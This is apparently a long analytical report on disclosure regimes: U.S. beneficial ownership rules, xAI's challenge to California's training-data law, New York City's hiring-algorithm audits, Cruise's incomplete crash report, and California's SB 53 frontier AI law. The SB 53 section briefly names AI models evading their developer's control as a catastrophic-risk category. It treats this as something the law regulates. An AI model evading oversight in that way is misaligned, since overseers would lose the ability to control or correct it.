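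FinCEN's main argument was cost. It had estimated that companies, most of them small, legitimate businesses, would spend $21.7 billion on labour for initial reports in the first year. Banks would also continue to ask corporate customers who owned them. These points matter, but the database exists to help investigators find the few dishonest owners, so it can be valuable even though most owners are honest. Investigators also can't ask a shell company's bank about the company unless they know which bank it uses. FinCEN conceded that it had not yet been able to do the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost information.

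FinCEN also did not ask for public comments first. It said there was no time before the March 21 deadline, which it had set only a month earlier.

Courts were still deciding whether Congress had the power to pass the Corporate Transparency Act when the Treasury exempted American companies from the duty to disclose their owners. Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the Act and lifted an order that had protected members of a small business association. Because of the exemption, the ruling did not restore the duty for American companies.

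The exemption became permanent in August 2026. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) also announced that FinCEN would delete what Americans had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

On October 27, 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in Oregon to challenge the rule. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) sets out their claims that FinCEN exceeded its powers, skipped required steps and planned to delete the exempted companies' data by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) explains that American companies remain exempt while the case continues, and that it is unclear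 whether FinCEN has begun deleting the data. The states have a plausible argument that Congress did not intend the power to add exemptions to be used to exempt almost everyone the Act applied to. If they win, the duty to report could return, but FinCEN would have to collect any deleted records again.

The Treasury narrowed the duty to disclose company ownership in less than a month because the Act let it make exceptions, whereas Congress spent six years on bills to weaken the best mode requirement.

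### xAI's suit against California

AB 2013, a California law on training data transparency, shows how compelled speech doctrine applies to AI developers. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians since January 1, 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it.

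Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the California law took effect, and published its own brief summary the next day. It argued that the law was unconstitutional because it compelled xAI to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation, and was too vague. On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued.

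The speech claim depends largely on which of three tests applies:

| Test | Usual subject | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech outside commerce | A compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product or service | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest, without undue burden |

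xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Its lawyers say that the law singles out a subject for compelled speech and aims to influence what its models say by exposing supposed bias in their data. They would also confine *Zauderer* to misleading advertising, or at least to speech that proposes a sale. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people choose between AI systems. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which supports the state, argues that the relaxed test should cover laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

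If governments can require any disclosure they call factual, they can make companies publicise whatever officials want the public to worry about. But Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, warns that confining *Zauderer* to advertising could constrain financial, environmental and health disclosure rules as well as laws on AI.

Bernal chose the middle test. He reasoned, in extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), that the summaries are commercial speech because they help potential users decide whether to rely on a model. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether the developer trained the model on medical data. The complaint about bias came from a union federation's arguments for the bill, not from its text.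 Bernal was inclined to think the law would also meet *Zauderer*, but hesitated because the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its free speech claim, which was not enough to suspend the law.

xAI's trade secret claim failed for lack of detail. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), trade secrets can count as property that the government may not take without compensation. PPC Land (2026) reports that xAI relied on generalities about the industry and did not say that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. Proving this in public could reveal the secrets, although courts can receive them under seal. The judge also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

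xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a ruling for xAI might not settle whether it is constitutional.

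Other developers' summaries help California's case but also show how little the law may achieve. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published one, and OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into broad categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. If California accepts this as enough, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose a valuable secret, but the public will learn little. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders need data disclosures to check whether developers have done it. A summary like OpenAI's would not let them check.

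### Which AI disclosures are more exposed

The safest duties require a developer to disclose facts in defined terms, such as how much computing power it used, what score a model got on a specified test or whether a defined incident took place. The developer may not want to reveal these facts, but doing so doesn't require it to endorse an opinion.

Disclosures that require a judgment on a disputed subject are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law that made developers describe their models as biased or unsafe would invite the same objection, as well as the one that defeated the conflict minerals label. A duty to report dangerous capabilities could avoid much of this risk by requiring test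 results and methods and leaving the regulator to draw conclusions, as EPA does from chemical studies.

Whether a disclosure duty survives a court challenge also depends on who receives the disclosure. Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public. Such a duty would ordinarily face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, and AB 2013 avoided it only because the summaries inform potential customers. That reasoning is hard to apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, since nobody outside is deciding whether to buy it. For such a model, a confidential report to a regulator would probably be easier to defend than a public report. But reporting to the government does not fully solve the problem, since the social media companies in *X Corp.* also reported to the state, which published what they sent.

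Trade secret claims are strongest when a law requires detailed public disclosure of work done before the law existed, because the developer could reasonably have expected to keep that work private. California's AB 2013 reaches back to 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. The state's later law on frontier AI lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve. But the redactions may also hide information outsiders need to check the disclosure, as happened when chemical companies reported a hazard but withheld the chemical's name.

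## New York City's hiring algorithm audits: employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of software that scores or ranks job applicants, but only if the software carries enough weight in their decisions. In practice, each employer judges whether it does. An applicant who finds no disclosure therefore usually can't tell whether the employer owed one, whereas a redaction at least shows the reader that something is missing.

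The city passed the law in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what an employer must do before using a covered tool for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one.

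### What an audit reveals

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In one of DCWP's examples, a résumé screening tool passes 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply.

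Publishing a low ratio could still be expensive, because it gives rejected applicants and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) evidence for a discrimination case. The city's penalty for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and applicants can't sue under Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and argues that federal or private lawsuits can cost far more. The case it cites is a poor example, because iTutorGroup paid only $365,000, less than that maximum, to settle EEOC claims that its software rejected older applicants. But the city would have to fine an employer every day for a year to reach the maximum, and an employer that thinks this unlikely may still find it cheaper not to publish.

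### How an employer can conclude that it is exempt

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgment. Under DCWP's final rule, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's opinion.

Suppose two companies buy the same résumé-scoring program to help choose whom to interview. The first gives the program's score 40 percent of the weight, and gives experience and a recruiter's reading of the application 30 percent each. The law covers this company because the score counts for more than either of the other factors. The second company weighs all three equally and never uses the score to overrule the other two, so the law doesn't require it to get an audit, even though the score may decide many close cases.

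Few outsiders could check those weights, and many employers may not assign any. If a recruiter glances at a score, skims the résumé and makes a decision, the company's lawyers can plausibly say the score was one factor among several. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also notes that the definition leaves out many systems in which a person makes the final decision.

DCWP revised its definitions twice after public comments. The second draft changed the definition of a covered tool to give it "greater focus", and the final rule broadened the kinds of software that could count. After both changes, employers still judged for themselves how much they relied on the software.

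There is a case for basing coverage on how employers use a tool. A score that recruiters mostly ignore can do little harm, and the rule gives employers a reason to rely less on software. But it also lets an employer avoid the audit by deciding that it isn't covered, which weakens one of the law's best features. Covered employers must commission an audit, whereas chemical companies can avoid reporting a hazard by never testing for it.

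### What 155 students found

Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked everything the students found. They and the advocacy group Consumer Reports also emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

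| Employers | Number examined | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a notice and an audit. The students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit.

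The sample came mostly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they had found in an earlier search for published audits, which probably inflated the 5 percent publication rate. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

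Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level for some group. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers also knew of an employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. This is what one would expect to see if employers were hiding bad results, but it doesn't prove that they were.

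### Why a missing audit proves so little

It would be wrong to conclude that 95 percent of these employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider finds no disclosure and can't tell whether the employer owed one. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. Under DCWP's rule, only some of them would be violations:

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
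|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but is withholding the results | Yes, if it is still using a covered tool |
| It sent the notice by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
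| It posted the documents where few people would look | Probably, because the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

Sponsors have to register clinical trials before the results are due, so public trackers can calculate how many results are overdue. New York City has no register of employers that use hiring software, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) doesn't collect the audits in one place. Researchers can therefore count the employers that publish audits, but they can't tell how many employers are required to.

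Even a published audit doesn't settle whether the law applies. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it stated its opinion that the law didn't cover its tool. Some employers may publish audits to be safe or to impress applicants.

### An enforcer that waited for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. But a rejected applicant rarely knows that software scored her résumé, let alone how much the score counted. The employer is supposed to send her a notice about the software, and breaking the law by not sending it also makes a complaint less likely.

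The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the test calls were misrouted and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. They work for a consultancy that sells bias audits, which gives them an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with the law firm's.

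DCWP also received few real complaints. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), a local news article written with the help of AI, reports that the auditors counted two. DCWP's commissioner likewise told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach" (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this.

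DCWP reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods those auditors used, and how the companies published the results. Some companies may account for more than one of the 17, and the violations were not proven, but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline judgments. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

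All 32 companies had already published an audit. DCWP took their names from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations therefore came from employers that had at least tried to comply, and the reviews could not show how many others had wrongly decided that the law didn't apply to them.

### The city's response

DCWP told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because a department that looks mainly at complaints and published audits would see little evidence even if violations were common.

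Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better records, and help from the city's technology office in reviewing audits. It also agreed to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations the auditors had found. As a result, DCWP could still do little about employers that publish nothing.

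It is unclear whether the law let DCWP investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that it did not, but the state auditors concluded that it did. The auditors seem more likely to be right, since DCWP blamed a lack of resources for its approach and had already reviewed 32 companies without having received complaints about them. DCWP's commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

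In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had previously run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale describes a more aggressive agency with a new research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

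These changes make the city more likely to investigate an employer that has published nothing. A bill introduced in May, described in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), would add an AI oversight office to the department, with an online complaint portal. The portal would fix the misdirected calls, but applicants would still need to know that an employer had used a tool before they could complain.

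### Did employers stop using the tools?

The low numbers may also mean that the law is working in an unexpected way, because an employer that doesn't want to pay for an audit or publish its results can stop using the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for its New York City jobs but still used them elsewhere. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

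Those replies don't show how common this was. Most employers did not answer, and those with something to hide were probably less likely to. Employers that said the law didn't apply to them may also have never used such a tool, stopped using one, or decided that its score was only one factor among several. Surveys from 2022 and 2023 found that AI hiring tools were common and spreading, but they covered a much wider range of tools than the law does.

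If employers dropped the tools, hiring wouldn't necessarily become fairer. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits of human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

Software vendors' records could help show how employers responded to the law. If employers dropped the tools because of it, use of the tools for New York City jobs should have fallen around July 2023, while the same companies' use in other cities held steady. If use didn't fall, employers must have complied where outsiders couldn't see it, decided they were exempt, or ignored the law.

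Investigators would need employers' hiring records to tell whether a claimed exemption is genuine. Suppose a company says that a program's score is a minor factor, but its records show that 48 of the 50 people it interviewed were among the 100 highest scorers out of 1,000 applicants. The score probably mattered more than the company admits. But the pattern could also arise because good experience both raised applicants' scores and impressed recruiters. Investigators could test this by comparing how often the company interviewed applicants with similar experience but different scores.

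Researchers can't demand such records, and DCWP would have to examine them one employer at a time. *Null Compliance* instead proposes covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result. An investigator would then only have to prove that the employer used the system, and could do so with the vendor's records.

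## Cruise's crash report: a disclosure duty that was enforced

New York employers judge for themselves whether the hiring law covers their software. A company whose driverless car hits a pedestrian has much less room to dispute whether it must report, because the crash triggers the duty. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), reported such a crash in October 2023 but left out that its car had dragged the victim along the street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit within a month. By the end of 2024, Cruise had also agreed to pay three penalties and accepted responsibility for filing a false report.

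### The standing order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can order companies to file reports. On June 29, 2021, it served a standing order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). Reports under NHTSA's older rules contained little information about automated driving. They arrived only quarterly, covered only incidents that someone had blamed on a defect, and did not identify which vehicles had automated systems, according to the agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, filed in 2026.

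The order covers automated driving systems like Cruise's, which do all the driving, and driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person stays alert. The version in force at the time of the crash took effect on May 15, 2023, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). Companies had one day to report a crash if the system had been on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to file an updated report within ten days. The form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and NHTSA could treat each day of non-compliance as a separate violation.

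To tell whether it must report, a chemical company has to decide whether a finding suggests a "substantial risk", while a company covered by the standing order mostly needs to know that its car hit someone.

### What Cruise left out

The most detailed account of the crash and its aftermath is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a street in downtown San Francisco against the light when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

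A Cruise engineer used the car's data to work out what had happened and posted it in a company chat channel at 3:45 a.m. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

| Recipient | What Cruise provided | Did it disclose the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters, October 3 | A video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately afterwards | No |
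| NHTSA briefing, 10:30 a.m. | A summary, and a video that kept cutting out | No |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 a.m. | A summary and a video | Nobody mentioned it, and the two sides dispute what the video showed |
| CPUC, phone call at about 12:30 p.m. | A summary | No |
| NHTSA, 1:40 p.m. | The full 45-second video | Only in the video |
| NHTSA one-day report, 2:37 p.m. | A written account | No |
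| City police, fire and transit officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, played several times | Yes, when officials asked |
| NHTSA ten-day report, October 10 | The same account, with a note that there were no updates | No |
| CPUC, October 19 | A written account and the full video | Only in the video |
| NHTSA 30-day report, November 3 | A revised account | Yes |

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed their car and did not mention the Nissan. The DMV's director was also due at Cruise's offices that day to discuss expanding the company's San Francisco fleet. The staff who briefed officials planned to play the full video and answer questions. But when the video failed, nobody described what it would have shown, even though the staff's notes from a preparatory meeting record the deputy general counsel calling the dragging the "biggest issue candidly".

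The written reports were a separate failure. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report and sent it for approval to several people, including that same deputy general counsel. Nobody pointed out the omission. A week later the paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition, and the paralegal filed the old account again without a lawyer reviewing it. The 30-day report included the dragging only after GM urged Cruise to add it.

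### How the omission came out

NHTSA found the omission by watching the video, which it had requested that morning and received from Cruise an hour before Cruise filed the report. City officials had also seen the dragging. One local politician, Aaron Peskin, told a *Forbes* reporter about it, and on October 6 the magazine published what appears to be the first public account. The DMV says it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It requested the full video on October 10 and received it on October 13. On October 16, DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them.

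On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The department's reasons were that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely to accidents involving pedestrians, and that Cruise's failure to disclose the second movement had made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. To get the permit back, Cruise would have to fix the problem and explain why it had not shared complete data.

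Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change their software. GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of Cruise's almost 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024).

On June 20, 2024, the CPUC approved a settlement that fined Cruise $112,500. This was the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. According to SFist (2024), the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

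On September 30, 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise for leaving one fact out of a crash report, Chapman (2024) reports in *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*. A two-year consent order also gave Cruise a much broader duty to disclose. The company had to tell NHTSA how many miles its cars drove, which traffic laws they broke and what major software changes it made, and had to meet the agency every quarter.

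The criminal case ended on November 14, 2024 (Shepardson, *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report*, 2024). Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years and drop it if the company kept to the terms.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

After reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current and former staff, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility ten months later for a charge of providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation.

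The law firm's conclusion deserves some caution, because Cruise and GM were its clients and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, also notes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover GM's. The report does include unfavourable evidence about Cruise, in second-hand accounts that an employee was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging and said "we dodged a bullet". The firm also makes the good point that anyone trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA would hardly have sent it the full video. Cruise's admission doesn't settle the matter either, because a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Most plausibly, some employees were content for officials not to notice, but nobody organised a cover-up.

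NHTSA's form called for a description of what happened after the crash, so Cruise's account, which stopped at the impact, was false even though the agency already had the video. The criminal case therefore did not depend on a cover-up.

### Why enforcement worked

Cruise could not plausibly hide the crash itself, because emergency crews had freed the woman from under the car. The car's cameras had recorded her being dragged, and regulators knew that a recording probably existed and whom to ask for it. A bystander's video showed where the car ended up, and a Cruise engineer pointed out that anyone comparing it with footage from before the impact could tell the car had moved.

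The written report also mattered because NHTSA could compare it with the video. Cruise decided that the DMV's accident form, which asks for a narrative, did not apply to cars operating under its type of permit, so the DMV had to rely on what its officials remembered seeing in a meeting. They said the video had stopped before the dragging, most of the Cruise staff present said they had played all of it, and a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

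Cruise had a harder time sustaining the omission because there were several enforcers. The city officials who saw the full video had no power over Cruise's permit, but the DMV could learn from another agency what Cruise had failed to tell it. Smart Cities Dive reports that the Justice Department and the federal securities regulator also opened investigations.

The permit gave the DMV a sanction it could use within weeks and without going to court. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which would do little to deter a subsidiary of GM. DuPont's fine over PFOA was almost five times as large. Losing the permit halted Cruise's driverless business in its home city and its plans to expand there. The crash would have done some of that damage even if Cruise had been candid, since the DMV also thought the cars were unsafe. But concealment gave the department a second reason to act and made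 Cruise's assurances about safety harder to believe.

Criminal liability came last and served a different purpose, encouraging cooperation. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and sharing some privileged documents. A company that expects only a small fine has much less reason to do these things.

Cruise also amended its reports on four other crashes to add detail, which suggests that incomplete reports of less publicized crashes could go unchallenged. One well-enforced case does not show that companies usually report fully.

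### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA relaxed the order on April 24, 2025, and the changes took effect on June 16. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to file a ten-day update, but must report important new information by the middle of the following month. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes involving automated driving systems, and of driver-assistance crashes where the only trigger was that a vehicle needed towing. Consumer Reports criticised the towing change, arguing that NHTSA should be strengthening the programme instead.

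The agency expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down 39 percent from an estimated 31,319. Much of the drop comes from ending duplicate reports of the same crash, and some from better estimates and companies' growing experience, so it doesn't mean companies will disclose 39 percent less. NHTSA still expects more than 9,000 initial crash reports a year. A company in Cruise's position would still have to report, because its car had struck a pedestrian.

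The longer deadline is harder to judge. NHTSA says it often did not follow up on one-day reports for several days, and companies usually contact it directly about notable crashes. Five days would have given Cruise's paralegal time to find out about the dragging, but would also have given its executives time to see what had leaked. The report would have been due on October 7, a day after the *Forbes* story.

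The amendment also stopped requiring companies with no new or updated crashes to file a monthly report confirming this. These reports took time and gave NHTSA little information about crashes, but a company that had hidden a crash would have had to sign a false report.

The duty is still temporary and will expire in April 2028, three years after the amendment, unless NHTSA renews it. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. However, companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of the narrative confidential, and Cruise left the dragging out of its narrative.

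### When the evidence is a test result

Suppose staff at an AI developer test an unreleased model and find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The test may leave records as detailed as the video from Cruise's cameras, but unlike the crash, it happens out of public view. NHTSA could ask for the video because it knew about the crash, but a regulator can't ask for the records of a test it doesn't know about.

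The only witnesses would be employees and perhaps outside contractors. They could report the result, but at Cruise more than 100 employees knew about the dragging on the first morning, and the DMV still learned of it from another agency. More regulators would not help much if they all depended on the developer for the facts.

Withdrawing a permit works only if the company needs it for something it wants to do. Cruise needed a permit to put driverless cars on public roads. If a government licensed the release of AI models, it would have similar power over a developer that wanted to sell a model, but less over one that kept its model for internal use.

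Criminal liability is the easiest part to apply to AI developers, because a false report to a federal agency can be a crime whether it concerns a crash or an experiment. But a developer that files nothing has made no false statement. One remedy, modeled on NHTSA's old monthly confirmations, is to make developers certify regularly that they have no reportable test results. A developer would then have to lie to hide a result, but someone would still have to prove the lie, just as they would if every patent applicant were asked about a preferred method.

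## California's frontier AI law: what it requires and who can check

Since January 1, 2026, the largest AI developers have had to tell California about the risks of models that only their own staff use. The duty comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law also makes developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but gives the state few ways to check whether their disclosures are complete.

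SB 53 is a smaller replacement for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compares the two in its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would have made developers take safety precautions before training a large model, hire independent auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 instead requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk, and then to do what they said.

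A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only harm that results from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

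The law applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are large frontier developers and have more duties.

### Six duties

| Duty | Who receives the information | Does the public see it? | Who could detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public | Yes, apart from redactions | Anyone, if there is no framework; mostly staff, if the developer ignores it |
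| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | The public | Yes, apart from redactions | Anyone who knows the model is above the threshold; researchers can test some of the claims |
| Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No | The office, if no summary arrives; staff, if a summary leaves something out |
| Report critical safety incidents | The same office, or the police or another authority in an emergency | Only anonymized yearly totals | Staff, victims and sometimes bystanders |
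| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Whoever hears or reads the statement | Usually | Staff, or anyone who obtains the developer's records |
| Let certain employees report dangers without punishing them | The Attorney General, federal authorities or company managers | Only anonymized yearly totals | The employee |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how a large developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it reviews the risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, a critique from an advocacy group, points out that a company could write that it does essentially nothing because it thinks the risks are unimportant. If a developer promises something,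 it has to keep the promise until it changes the framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it, so it could apparently drop a safeguard just before a release and tell the public up to a month later.

A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public therefore learns about a dangerous capability when the model comes out, which may be months after the developer found it.

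The state may hear earlier through the summaries on internal use, which are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 does not specify what information about internal use a developer must give. It suggests useful facts such as how long the models work without human direction and what share of the changes to the developer's training systems a human expert reviews. Unless the law requires such facts, a developer could describe months of testing in a few vague paragraphs.

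The duty to summarize covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. Chemical companies can avoid disclosure the same way, but SB 53 makes this harder because a large developer's framework must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use. If the developer commits to quarterly tests in its framework, skipping them is a breach, though probably only its staff would know.

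Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incident types the law defines involve harm that has already happened. Members of the public can also report incidents, through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's.

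The ban on false statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects honest mistakes about a fast-changing technology, but a lawsuit may then depend on what the developer's staff knew at the time, as best mode cases did.

### One enforcer

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue. It is also less than Cruise's federal fine for one incomplete crash report.

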